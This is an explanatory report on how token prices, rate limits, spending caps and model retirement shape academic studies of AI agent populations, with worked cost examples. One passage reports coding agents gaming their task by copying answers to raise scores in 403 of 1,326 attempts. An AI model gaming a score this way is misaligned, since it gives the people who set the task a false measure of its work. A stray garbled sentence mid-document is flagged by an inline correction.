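# API costs, rate limits and research access as constraints on academic studies of AI agent populations

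## Agent-population studies and what they need from model providers

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Meta's Llama, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI agent is a language model plus code that carries out the model's chosen action, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next action. An agent-population study is an experiment in which many agents interact and researchers study an outcome for the group as a whole, such as whether the agents settle on a common rule or use up a shared resource.

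University researchers who study agent populations usually use company-built models, and often pay the developer or a hosting firm for each request. A study can cost tens of dollars or many thousands. Companies also limit how much each account can use and retire old models. These constraints affect which experiments get done, how large they are, and whether anyone can check them afterwards.

### An example: agreeing on a name

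The naming game is a simple laboratory model of how conventions arise. Players meet in random pairs, each picks a name, and they score if the names match. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced the human players of earlier experiments with language-model agents, 24 to a group in the standard set-up. The agents chose from ten letters of the alphabet instead of names. Both gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see its own last five games, including its partners' choices, but was not told about a wider population or instructed to seek general agreement.

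With three of the four models tested, the whole group was still using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer to agree. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, at a similar speed.

In one version, the agents could choose only between the letters Q and M. When Ashery and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 agents with no history to choose 10,000 times, the agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet groups of these agents tended to end up on M because of how each agent responded to its first few games. At first, an agent almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, whether the letter was Q or M. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the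 time. By the third game, M's overall share was 56%. From then on, agents were more likely to meet M in a successful game, which reinforced it until everyone used it.

A test of one agent with an empty memory would have missed this bias. Giving the agent the right history would have exposed it, which is in effect how Ashery and colleagues traced the mechanism, but researchers can't write that test until they know which histories a group produces. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson makes the general point about safety that a group may lack properties its members have, or have properties that none of them has.

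*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simulations of one person, small teams of specialised agents that cooperate on a task such as writing software, and societies of agents whose social dynamics are under study. A researcher working with a team asks whether the software works, while one studying a society asks what effects the agents' interaction had. Agent-population studies belong in the society category, although many of the simulations the paper surveys use agents as stand-ins for people, whereas Ashery and colleagues were interested in the agents themselves.

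### One round, step by step

The code around the model is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for everything that builds prompts, processes answers and keeps the loop running. In a population study, the researcher writes the harness, which handles most of the bookkeeping.

At the start of a round, the harness pairs the agents and writes a prompt for each one. In the naming game, the prompt contains the rules, the agent's recent games, its score, the available letters in a freshly shuffled order, and an instruction on how to format the answer. The harness sends this text to the provider's API (application programming interface), through which one program requests work from another. Each request is known as a call. The provider runs the model on its own machines and sends text back. Ashery and colleagues had the agents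 state their choice before their reason, so that the wording of the reason could not sway the choice. The harness then extracts the letter from the reply, compares it with the partner's, adjusts both scores, and adds the game to both memories.

An agent is a record on the researcher's computer. The model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt must include everything the agent is supposed to remember. Providers measure text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and charge for both the tokens they receive and those they return, so a long memory adds to the cost of every turn. (Some charge less for cached input, meaning text they have recently processed and now receive again.) Researchers can often send all the calls in a round together, but the prompts for the next round depend on the replies from this one, so the rounds must run in sequence even if more hardware is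 available.

It matters a good deal which model version an experiment uses. Ashery and colleagues recorded their Claude version as claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620, which is a snapshot, a fixed version with its date in the final digits. Providers also offer aliases, names that they can point to a newer model at any time, so an experiment that calls an alias may change models halfway through without any change in its code.

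Claude is a closed model, so outsiders can use it only through a provider's service. The Llama models are open-weight: Meta publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Ashery and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 2 on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, and used the two newer Llamas through Hugging Face's hosted API. Researchers who use open-weight models may therefore still rely on a provider, but they can move to another one or to their own hardware. They often can't do this with frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

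### N, T, R and M

Four numbers fix the size of a study.

- N denotes the number of agents in the population.
- T denotes the number of rounds, where a round is one turn for every agent.
- R denotes the number of runs, where a run is one complete simulation from a fresh start.
- M denotes the number of models on which the researcher repeats the experiment.

If every agent makes one call per round, then

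calls = N × T × R × M.

The naming game had 24 agents and converged in about 15 rounds. If a round is 12 random pairings, so that each agent plays once on average, one run needs about 360 calls. Forty runs need 14,400, and forty runs on each of four models need 57,600. These totals only roughly estimate the number of calls Ashery and colleagues made. Their count of which letters won covers 40 runs for two of the models but only 27 for Claude and 20 for Llama 2, and they made many more calls to test single agents and to check that the models understood the rules.

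People new to the subject are most likely to underrate R, the number of runs. The model picks its words partly at random and the pairings are also random, so two runs with identical settings can end on different letters. Each run is one observation of a group, however many calls it uses. The 10,000 calls in the test of single agents gave 10,000 observations, enough to estimate a share near one half to within about 1 percentage point either way at the 95% level. The 14,400 calls behind forty runs give only forty observations, with a margin of about 15 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many runs. Forty runs are enough to detect a strong bias but might well miss a mild one.

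M matters because groups built on different models can behave very differently. Ashery and colleagues planted agents that always played the rival letter and measured what share of the group it took to overturn a settled convention. The share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, and also depended on which letter the group had settled on. Some of this spread may not come from the models, since the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents and a shorter memory (2% of 48 is a single agent). Still, the figures give reason to be wary of a general claim that rests on one model.

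Some researchers want to raise T because they think short games leave out most of what is interesting about societies. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, call for open-ended simulations in which agents and environment keep changing each other, and list scaling among the obstacles. One existing project with a long run is the AI Village, set up by the research initiative AI Digest. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it began with four agents that had a shared goal, a computer each and a group chat, and was still running daily after more than a year. Its T is very large, but its N is very small compared with that of naming-game studies. A study with a large N, a large T and enough runs to support a statistical claim costs much more.

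### Why do this outside the companies?

One reason for academics to study agent populations is that AI companies, which own the models and the hardware, have published little on the subject. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, 19 were about the inner workings of models, and none was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues also considered the companies' incentives. When an interaction between several firms' agents causes harm, it is hard to say whose product failed, so each firm has less reputation at stake, and regulators would struggle to write rules for such cases. However, firms do have some incentive to work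 on the problem, because customers will want agents that cooperate well. Delaney and colleagues concluded that multi-agent safety may progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or academia.

The figure of zero overstates the gap, as they acknowledge. They put each paper in a single category, and their search missed relevant DeepMind work such as Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents. The count is also two years old, and companies have done more since. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the company's own early experiments and considerable uncertainty about what interaction between agents looks like at scale. Little of this work has reached routine testing, however. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the system cards companies publish about their models contain almost no multi-agent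 evaluations. The exceptions he lists are Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. One might discount his sense of neglect a little because he works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on this subject, but his list is easy to check.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues more broadly that corporate research concentrates on models before release and neglects their effects on users and society. It recommends giving outsiders more access to data on how deployed systems behave. Agent-population studies use API access, and cheap API calls can't replace deployment data, because a simulation shows only how agents behave in the environment the researcher built. Researchers still have to check whether agents behave the same way elsewhere.

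Agents from rival companies will interact in markets and over email, but as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, developers build and test their systems in isolation. Testing these systems together may require developers to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial sensitivity could hinder this coordination, and suggest that governments could help to broker it. Academics seem to be in an easier position, because someone with an account at each of three providers can put all three companies' models into one population without asking the companies to cooperate, as long as their ordinary terms of use allow the experiment.

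I wouldn't be the right phrase for a company to call this impossible on its own side, since firms can reach agreements too.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph directly above is garbled and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

Outside researchers' advantage is mainly that they can start without negotiating. A company can also buy calls to a rival's model, and an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists joint safety testing as one way AI companies could collaborate. Two companies testing jointly could share unreleased models and internal records, which no outsider sees.

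Mixing models within a population also multiplies the work. Ashery and colleagues used a single model in each population and left mixtures to future research. Four models make four uniform populations, but they also make six pairs, each with many possible proportions. In a study of mixtures, the last factor in the formula is the number of mixtures, which can be far larger than M.

### What the provider controls

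The researcher chooses N, T, R and M, and the provider sets the terms for the resulting API calls. Those choices and the price per token determine the cost. A rate limit, which caps requests or tokens per unit of time, determines how fast the calls can run. A spending cap, which limits what an account may spend in a month, can halt an experiment even when the researcher has the money to continue. Providers also retire models. A deprecated model still works but has an announced end date. Once retired, it is no longer available for ordinary requests, so a researcher without special access cannot add more runs.

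These restrictions affect studies differently. A rate limit that doubles an experiment's running time doesn't change the result if the researcher can wait. A budget that covers only ten of forty planned runs makes the result less precise. But if an effect appears only among 500 agents and the budget covers 20, the study can't detect it, and if a provider retires a closed snapshot before anyone has repeated the experiment, nobody can repeat it on that model. The question is therefore which studies price, usage limits and retirement rule out, and which they only make slower or smaller.

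## What a run costs

Providers charge for model use per million tokens. Input, the text a researcher sends, has one price, cached input has a lower one, and output, the text the model writes, has the highest. On a single model, a study costs

cost = R × N × T × c × (u × p_u + h × p_h + o × p_o)

- R, N and T are the numbers of runs, agents and rounds.
- c is the number of calls behind each agent's turn.
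- u, h and o are the average numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens in a call.
- p_u, p_h and p_o are the prices of those tokens.

A study on several models needs this sum for each one, since both prices and token use differ between models.

Forty runs of the naming game, each with 24 agents and 15 rounds, take 14,400 calls. With 500 input tokens and 50 output tokens per call, they would cost about $43 on Claude Opus 5.5, or $0.003 per call. In October 2026 Anthropic charged $0.20 per million tokens for cached input on this model and gave that as 5% of the ordinary input price, so ordinary input cost $4 per million. The estimate uses that price and assumes that output cost five times as much, or $20 per million, the same ratio as for the earlier Opus 4.8 ($5 and $25).

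The factor c is 1 in the naming game, where an agent makes one call per turn, but many simulations split a turn into several steps and call the model for each. The practice goes back at least to *Generative Agents* (2023), an early simulation whose characters had memory, reflection and planning. *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent simulation of everyday life, calls the model separately within one turn to propose a work goal and a personal goal, choose between them, write several possible courses of action and judge what happened.

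### Memory

Because the harness resends an agent's history every round, prompts get longer as a run goes on. Suppose each round adds m tokens to that history. An agent then reads m tokens in the first round, 2m in the second and Tm in the last, which adds up to m × T(T+1)/2. For the whole population,

history tokens = N × m × T(T+1)/2.

Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples this figure. If every agent also reads what all the others wrote, the total is N times larger, and doubling the number of agents also quadruples it.

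A run with 100 agents, 50 rounds and 200 new tokens per agent per round uses 25.5 million input tokens if each agent reads only its own history. At $4 per million tokens, that costs $102. If each agent reads the whole population's history, the run uses 2.55 billion input tokens and costs $10,200. Neither figure includes the rules of the game or the agents' replies.

Shared histories also produce very long prompts. By round 50 each agent would be reading a million tokens, which may exceed the model's limit for one call. Long prompts can also cost more per token. Gong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which is much cheaper than Opus, and recorded its 2026 prices per million tokens as $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.20 for output. The input price doubled for any request above 272,000 tokens. Prompts in the shared-history example pass that length in round 14, so a run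 on Luna would cost about $984 for input instead of $510 at the base price.

The simplest way to save money is to limit how much history each agent sees. If each agent sees only its last five rounds, as in the naming game, the private histories shrink from 25.5 million tokens to 4.8 million and cost $19. After the fifth round, the cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the limit also changes the experiment, because an agent can no longer respond to a betrayal or a promise from ten rounds ago.

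Another option is to have the model summarise old history, which requires extra calls and loses detail. To measure that loss, Gong and colleagues wrote 80 four-choice questions about a 60-day simulation. Half of the questions required information from long periods or several characters. On these harder questions, GPT-5.6 Luna got 90% right when it could read the full record. With only its own running notes and the last three days of the record, it got 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, fell from 93% to 35%. The questions all came from one simulated history, and a researcher could write a better summariser, but such large drops suggest that agents with summaries may not behave like agents with full memories.

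A researcher can also limit which histories each agent reads. If each of the 100 agents reads ten histories instead of all of them, the shared-history bill falls from $10,200 to $1,020. This design is reasonable for studying a network of acquaintances but poor for studying a public forum.

### Cached input and hidden reasoning

A growing history is well suited to cached-input prices, because everything except the newest round is a repeat.

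Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour, and then the cached price each time a call reuses it. On Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and reusing it costs $0.20 per million. In the private-history example, the agents store one million new tokens over the run and reuse 24.5 million, which costs $9.90 instead of $102. With shared histories, the cost falls from $10,200 to about $990 if every agent stores its own copy, and further if all the prompts begin with the same transcript and can use one stored copy.

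These are best cases. If a round takes longer than the storage period, the study pays to store the history again. The repeated text must also match from the beginning of the prompt, so putting the current score or a newly shuffled list at the top loses the discount on everything below it.

A five-round memory has the same problem, because its oldest entry drops out every round and everything after it shifts. That design therefore gets no caching discount and costs $19, while sending the complete history with caching costs $9.90. At these prices, the full history is cheaper up to about 150 rounds. A researcher who shortens agents' memories to save money might spend more and run a less interesting experiment.

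Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, which is often longer than the visible answer. Many recent models work through a problem in text before they answer. Providers may hide this reasoning from the user, but they charge for it as output. If the agents in the $43 naming-game study had each produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning before choosing a letter, the study would have cost $331.

Published token counts don't always include this reasoning. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports 134.2 million output tokens for a large study of coding agents but leaves out the reasoning, which is one reason it gives the cost as "at least" $18,600. Gong and colleagues counted reasoning as output. A researcher who budgets from someone else's token counts needs to check whether they include reasoning.

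### A complete study for $139

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) gives an unusually full account of its costs. Qian, an independent researcher, paid for the work personally. The paper's two experiments on Claude Opus 4.8, reported in July 2026, used 43,074 calls, 16.67 million input tokens and 2.13 million output tokens. They cost $136.53, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Another 1,634 calls to Claude Sonnet 5 for debugging brought the total to $138.76.

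In most versions of the first experiment, three agents bet on the outcome of three coin flips. Each had partial information, such as the result of one flip or a reading that was wrong 10% of the time. The agents who bet on the right outcome split the pooled bets in proportion to their stakes.

Betting theory predicts that the difference between two agents' wealth growth rates equals the difference in how much they know. Qian measured both differences in nats, a unit of information in which a fair coin flip is worth 0.69, and set a tolerance of 0.05 in advance. The largest discrepancy was 0.046. In a separate 40-round market, an agent with a perfect reading competed against two with faulty readings and finished with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

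This first result mainly shows that Opus 4.8 can work out nearly correct probabilities in a small, clearly described problem. If agents state exactly correct probabilities, the predicted equality follows from algebra, and Qian calculated both sides of it from the same stated probabilities. In a harder control version, two signals were useless separately but together revealed the answer, and the model recovered 90% of the available information when shown both. A supporting prediction, that agents with identical information would end equally rich, held in only two of the four runs that could be scored, because the agents bet everything they had and a single different bet could ruin one of them for good.

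In the second experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a row. A reward rose to a peak at position 12, while a bonus was available only at position 0, which represented the behaviour a designer would want. Agents also gained a little by standing with their neighbours. Qian tried three sizes each of reward and bonus, and ran each of the nine combinations eight times.

The theory predicted that agents would stay spread out and that their average distance from position 0 would change smoothly with the two incentives. Instead, they clustered in all 72 runs. In the three incentive combinations where the bonus was larger than the peak reward, every agent stood at position 0 in every measured round. In the other six, the agents usually gathered at or near the peak. No combination produced the spread that the theory assumes, so Qian had to conclude, under rules fixed in advance,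 that the experiment could not test the theory.

When the two incentives were fairly close, some combinations gave different outcomes from run to run. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward and one ended near position 0. Qian suggests that interventions on such populations may switch them from one cluster to another or have no effect. This is plausible, but the results come from one model and a very simple environment.

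A single run of each combination could not have revealed this split. Eight runs were enough to reveal it but too few to estimate precisely how common each outcome is, since one in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about half. A run of that combination took 20 × 18 = 360 calls, or about $1.14 at the study's average price per call, so another hundred runs would have cost only about $114.

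The calls were cheap because they were short, averaging 387 input tokens and 49 output tokens. In the population experiment, an agent read the payoffs and its neighbours' positions. In the 40-round markets, it read its own signal, its wealth and the previous round's odds. Neither setup included a long transcript in the prompt. If each prompt had contained 10,000 tokens, the input for the same number of calls would have cost about $2,150 instead of $83.

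Qian ran an $8.76 pilot to check that agents responded to the incentives at all, which a much smaller model had failed to do in an earlier attempt. The code would stop making calls if spending reached $160, and Qian ordered the experiments so that there would be something publishable if the money ran out. Qian also saved every reply, so completed runs did not have to be paid for again when the computer running the study was replaced partway through.

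Some of the money still went on mistakes. In the first version of the 40-round markets, only 36% of the bets were readable, because agents often used up their output limit on reasoning before stating a bet. Qian had to fix the instructions and rerun the markets. The cost formula leaves out pilots and failed attempts, so a realistic budget needs to include them.

### A thousand agents with long prompts

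A population of 1,000 agents that interact for 100 rounds, with one call per agent per round, makes 100,000 calls. Suppose each call sends 10,000 tokens of uncached input, about what an agent accumulates in 50 rounds at 200 tokens a round, and returns 500 tokens. The run then uses a billion input tokens and 50 million output tokens. On Opus 5.5, it costs $4,000 for input and $1,000 for output. On GPT-5.6 Luna, at the prices Gong and colleagues recorded, it costs $200 for input and $60 for output.

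The table shows what happens to these totals when one assumption changes.

| Design | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| One run as described | $5,000 | $260 |
| One run with nine-tenths of the input cached | $1,680 | $103 |
| One run with 2,000 reasoning tokens added to each call | $9,000 | $500 |
| Forty runs as described | $200,000 | $10,400 |

The cached figures include the extra charge for storing the tenth of each prompt that is new. With caching, output makes up most of the bill on both models, so shorter replies would save more than shorter prompts.

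Anthropic also gives a 50% discount on calls submitted as a batch for later processing, according to its 2025 documentation. The discount can be combined with caching. Batching suits studies of agent populations because all the calls in one round can be submitted together. But rounds run in sequence, so a study with 100 rounds has to wait for 100 batches.

Repetition adds the most to a study's cost. A well-funded group might be able to afford one run on Opus 5.5 at $5,000, but forty runs cost $200,000, and a provider's monthly spending cap could stop the study even if a funder agreed to pay. A group with $20,000 could afford four runs on Opus 5.5 or 76 on Luna. The 76 runs would give a far more precise result, but only about populations of Luna agents.

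Most of the $5,000 in this example pays for the long prompts. With Qian's average call of 387 input and 49 output tokens, the 1,000-agent run would cost about $250 on Opus 5.5. The number of agents alone doesn't make a run expensive, since researchers have simulated 100,000 agents on a small model for about $60.

### What other researchers have paid

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Sale?*, simulated sales between a seller and a buyer, from the pitch to the customer's review. They reported average token use and cost for eight models. A simulation that ended in a purchase cost $0.0027 on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and $0.2022 on GPT-5.4, about 75 times as much. The researchers ran the open-weight models on their own hardware, so the costs reported for those models are estimates of what a hosting service would have charged.

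At these prices, thousands of simulations are affordable. Choi and colleagues ran 9,600 in one set of follow-up tests, or 1,200 per model. Running 1,200 would cost roughly $170 to $240 on GPT-5.4 and $2 to $3 on Qwen3-235B. But each simulation contains just two agents, and no information passes between pairs, so histories stay short and the total cost is proportional to the number of pairs. In a market where buyers read one another's reviews, the cost would grow faster than the number of buyers.

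Gong and colleagues put ten characters in a shared world for seven simulated days, with six time slots a day. They compared their system, E²Sim, with Concordia, an existing framework in which a "game master" decides the effects of characters' actions. At GPT-5.6 Luna prices, the same 420 turns cost an estimated $6.83 in E²Sim and $102.69 in Concordia.

Part of the difference comes from savings that other researchers could copy. E²Sim uses ordinary code instead of model calls where it can, gives each step only the information it needs, shortens outdated progress notes and keeps repeated text unchanged so that the provider can cache it. But the two systems also produce different simulations, and Gong and colleagues ran each only once for this comparison. They checked the effect of shortened prompts on individual components, not on whole simulated histories. The results show that software design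 can greatly affect cost, but not that E²Sim runs the same experiment for 7% of the price.

Individual agents can be far more expensive when they do their own research. In *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), agents forecast 330 real events from the first three months of 2026. They moved through the period day by day, searching a collection of over seven million news articles and revising their forecasts. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, answered about 25% of the questions correctly and took around 3,700 turns.

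One run cost about $50 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 on Qwen3.6 Plus. Checking the answers with another model added as much as $50, and the search system needed a data-centre GPU. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Goel and colleagues used the companies' coding subscriptions, at roughly $220 a month each, because API access was too expensive. They guessed, without measuring it, that the API might have cost ten times as much. The subscription price is also a poor guide to what another group would pay, because that depends on how much use the company allows for the monthly fee.

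Nearly all of these were studies of one agent at a time. In the one population experiment, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 made forecasts simultaneously and could see the group's average. Their forecasts moved towards that average, even though the scoring rewarded useful forecasts that differed from it, while the forecasts of copies working alone drifted apart. This suggests conformity, but the experiment was only a small demonstration. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's $50 per agent, 100 such agents would cost about $5,000 a run.

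Long tasks can be expensive even in studies that don't involve a population of agents. Chen, Lau and colleagues tested 13 coding agents on 34 machine-learning tasks, with three attempts at each, while a simulated user kept asking for a higher score. In 403 of the 1,326 attempts, the agent raised the score by a shortcut, such as copying the answers. Each attempt cost at least $14 on average and used 5.6 million input tokens.

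| Study | Date | Model | Amount of use | What it bought | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, with Sonnet 5 for debugging | 44,708 calls | Betting experiments and 104 runs of a 20-agent population | $138.76 |
| Goel and colleagues | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; Qwen3.6 Plus | At least 500 tool calls a run | One agent forecasting for three simulated months | About $50 a run; about $150 a run |
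| Goel and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.6 | About 3,700 turns in a GPT-5.5 run | The same task | About $220 a month per subscription; API perhaps ten times more |
| Gong and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna prices | 420 turns, several calls each | Ten characters for seven simulated days | $6.83 in E²Sim; $102.69 in Concordia |
| Choi and colleagues | July 2026 | Eight models | 17,500 to 62,900 input tokens per simulation | One seller and one buyer | $0.0017 to $0.2022 per simulation |
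| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 13 models | 1,326 runs, 7.45 billion input tokens | Coding agents working alone (not a population) | At least $18,600 |

The totals in the table are hard to compare because they cover such different runs. The cost of one agent for one turn is more informative. It was about $0.003 in Qian's study, $0.016 in E²Sim and $0.24 in Concordia. If a simulated day counts as a turn, it was about $0.57 for a FutureSim agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, 100 agents running for 100 turns would cost $32, $163, $2,445 and $5,700, respectively. These projections are rough because growing histories would make later turns more expensive. Qian's study had the cheapest turns on the list even though its model was by far the most expensive, which suggests that what an agent does in a turn can affect cost more than which company's model it uses.

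### Why cheaper tokens may not make studies cheaper

Token prices have fallen for some models. Claude Opus 4's standard prices in 2025 were $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, inferred from Anthropic's batch prices, which were half the standard rate. Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25 in 2026, and Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input. The price of cached input has fallen faster, from $1.50 on Claude Opus 3 to $0.50 on Opus 4.8 and $0.20 on Opus 5.5. At the same token counts, Qian's two experiments would have cost about $410 on Opus 4 and about $109 on Opus 5.5 now.

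But a researcher who needs a particular new model can't count on it being cheaper than the last one. Anthropic's 2025 price list shows the input price of its small model, Haiku, rising from $0.25 in version 3 to $0.80 in version 3.5. A later Anthropic price list has Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with limited availability, at $10 for input and $50 for output, twice the price of Opus 4.8.

A study's cost depends on both the price of tokens and the number used, and the number can grow much faster than prices fall. The price of Opus input fell by a factor of 3.75 between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, but going from Qian's 387-token prompts to 10,000-token prompts uses 26 times as much input. Agents that search, write code and reason at length use even more. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 was more accurate at high reasoning effort than at lower settings and made many more tool calls, although the highest setting brought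 no further gain. Researchers who want the best performance from their agents therefore have a reason to pay for the extra tokens.

In Choi and colleagues' figures, the model with the lower input price cost more per completed purchase. Input for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cost $0.039 per million tokens, compared with $0.071 for Qwen3-235B. But simulations with GPT-oss used nearly twice as much input, partly because its conversations were longer and were resent to the model at every turn. Its input bill was slightly higher, and a completed purchase cost $0.0035 in total, compared with $0.0027 for Qwen.

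Opus 4.8 input cost 25 times as much as Luna input, yet Qian's study made more than 43,000 calls for $139, while simulating one week for ten Concordia characters cost $103.

Researchers may also respond to lower prices by designing larger studies, but the cost of rereading agents' histories limits how much larger they can be. If agents reread their full histories every round without caching, total input grows with the square of the number of rounds, so a price 3.75 times lower pays for only about 1.9 times as many rounds. If every agent also reads every other agent's history, the same price cut pays for about 39% more agents and 39% more rounds when both increase by the same proportion.

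## How rate limits and spending caps restrict size and duration

A researcher who has the money for a study still has to get its calls through the provider's usage limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, as it stood on 1 December 2026, describes five kinds:

- A limit on requests per minute restricts how many calls an account can send.
- A limit on input tokens per minute restricts how much text it can send.
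- A limit on output tokens per minute restricts how much text the model can write for it.
- A ramp limit restricts how quickly its token use can grow.
- A monthly spending cap restricts its total bill.

When an account exceeds one of the first four limits, Anthropic refuses the call, and the harness can retry after a wait. An account that reaches its spending cap can't make more calls until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit sooner.

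### Why a burst can fail

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a token bucket, in which "tokens" are permits rather than pieces of text. The bucket refills continuously up to a maximum, and each call takes out the permits it needs. If too few are left, Anthropic refuses the call.

Studies of agent populations tend to send requests in bursts, because every agent's prompt is ready at the start of a round. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests per minute on Claude Opus 5.5, so one call from each of 1,000 agents would use only a quarter of a minute's allowance. But Anthropic warns that it may enforce limits over shorter intervals, for example by treating 60 requests per minute as one per second. Enforced that way, the limit would be about 67 requests per second, and Anthropic would refuse more than 900 of 1,000 calls sent in the same second. It would accept all 1,000 if the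 harness spread them evenly over 15 seconds.

A rate limiter that holds up to B permits and refills at r per minute needs at least (n − B)/r minutes to admit a burst of n calls. Anthropic publishes r, but B may be much smaller than a minute's allowance, so the harness should space out its calls.

*HiveMind* (2026) tested the effect of such spacing on simulated coding agents, using a mock server that imitated providers' limits and errors. A group of five agents finished its work without coordination. In groups of ten or more, 72% to 100% of agents failed without coordination, compared with 0% to 18% when a scheduler queued their calls. The scheduled runs took longer. The failure rates are high partly because each agent quit permanently at its first unrecoverable error. A harness that waits and retries should lose fewer agents.

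Retrying immediately can make things worse because refused calls also count towards the per-minute limit, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. OpenAI recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a small random delay, so that the agents don't all retry at the same moment.

A harness that spaces its calls evenly can still run into a ramp limit. Anthropic sets this limit at the account's highest recent per-minute use of the model plus a fixed step, and lowers it after a quiet period. A study that resumes after a week's break may have to build up its call rate gradually again.

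### The shortest possible round

For a population on one model, the rate limits set a minimum time for each round. In minutes, it is the largest of

- N × c / (requests per minute)
- N × c × u / (input tokens per minute)
- N × c × o / (output tokens per minute)

with the same symbols as in the cost formula. Cached input is missing from the formula because Anthropic doesn't count it towards the limit. (A full bucket at the start might save a minute or so over a whole run.)

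The table applies the formula to 1,000 agents that each make one call per round to Opus 5.5 on the lowest standard tier.

| Tokens per call | Time for requests | Time for input | Time for output | Shortest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 387 input, 49 output (the average in Qian's study) | 15 s | 12 s | 7 s | 15 s |
| 10,000 input, 500 output | 15 s | 5 min | 1 min 15 s | 5 min |
| 10,000 input, nine-tenths of it cached, 500 output | 15 s | 30 s | 1 min 15 s | 1 min 15 s |
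| 10,000 input, 2,500 output including reasoning | 15 s | 5 min | 6 min 15 s | 6 min 15 s |

The second row is the 1,000-agent example from the previous section. Its 100 rounds take at least 500 minutes, or about 8 hours, on Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 has an input limit of 500,000 tokens per minute on the same tier, instead of 2 million, so a round takes 20 minutes and the run takes 33 hours. A researcher can wait that long for one run, but forty runs would take 14 days on Opus 5.5 and 56 days on Fable 5.2. Running them in parallel wouldn't help, since they would share the same limits.

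Different models can also share rate limits. Anthropic counts use of Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 toward the same limits, so a researcher comparing them saves no time by running them simultaneously. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own limits.

These times are minimums. Anthropic describes its limits as the most an account may use and doesn't guarantee that much capacity. The model also takes time to answer each call, and an agent that makes several calls per turn often needs one reply before it can send the next.

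When a simulation stays below its rate limits, adding agents adds little time. *Shachi* (2025), a software framework for simulations with language-model agents, ran a simulated stock market on GPT-5 with all the agents' calls in parallel. The run took about 8 minutes with 50 agents and about 9 with 500. By contrast, *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023) reported that, with one API key, a round took 220 seconds for 10 agents and 1.9 hours for 100. The larger round had ten times as many agents but took 31 times as long, a steeper rise than a fixed limit would cause if each agent's use stayed the same.

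### When the spending cap comes first

Among its standard tiers, Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 on Start, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. The example run on Opus 5.5 costs $5,000, or $50 per round. At full speed, a Start account would reach its cap after 10 rounds, in 50 minutes. A Build account, which can run faster, would reach its cap after 20 rounds, in 40 minutes. The rate limits on both tiers would let the run finish within a day, but the spending caps would spread it over ten months on Start and five on Build.

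The run still costs $1,680 with 90% of its input cached, so caching doesn't solve this. The Scale tier allows exactly forty uncached runs a month, which leaves nothing for pilots or mistakes.

Anthropic moves accounts to higher tiers automatically, based on their usage history and standing, but does not publish a threshold. New accounts may start on an Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard ones. Researchers can also request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. This could be difficult for someone planning a first large study, who has no record of heavy use, though Anthropic says its support staff can raise limits in urgent cases.

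Anthropic sets limits for each organization, meaning an account in its system, and a university could have one or many. If all its labs share one account, the account should build up a usage history faster, but one lab's simulation can use up the capacity or monthly budget that another lab needs. An administrator can prevent this by giving each lab a workspace with its own lower limits. If each lab opens its own account, the labs don't compete, but each may have to start with the lowest limits.

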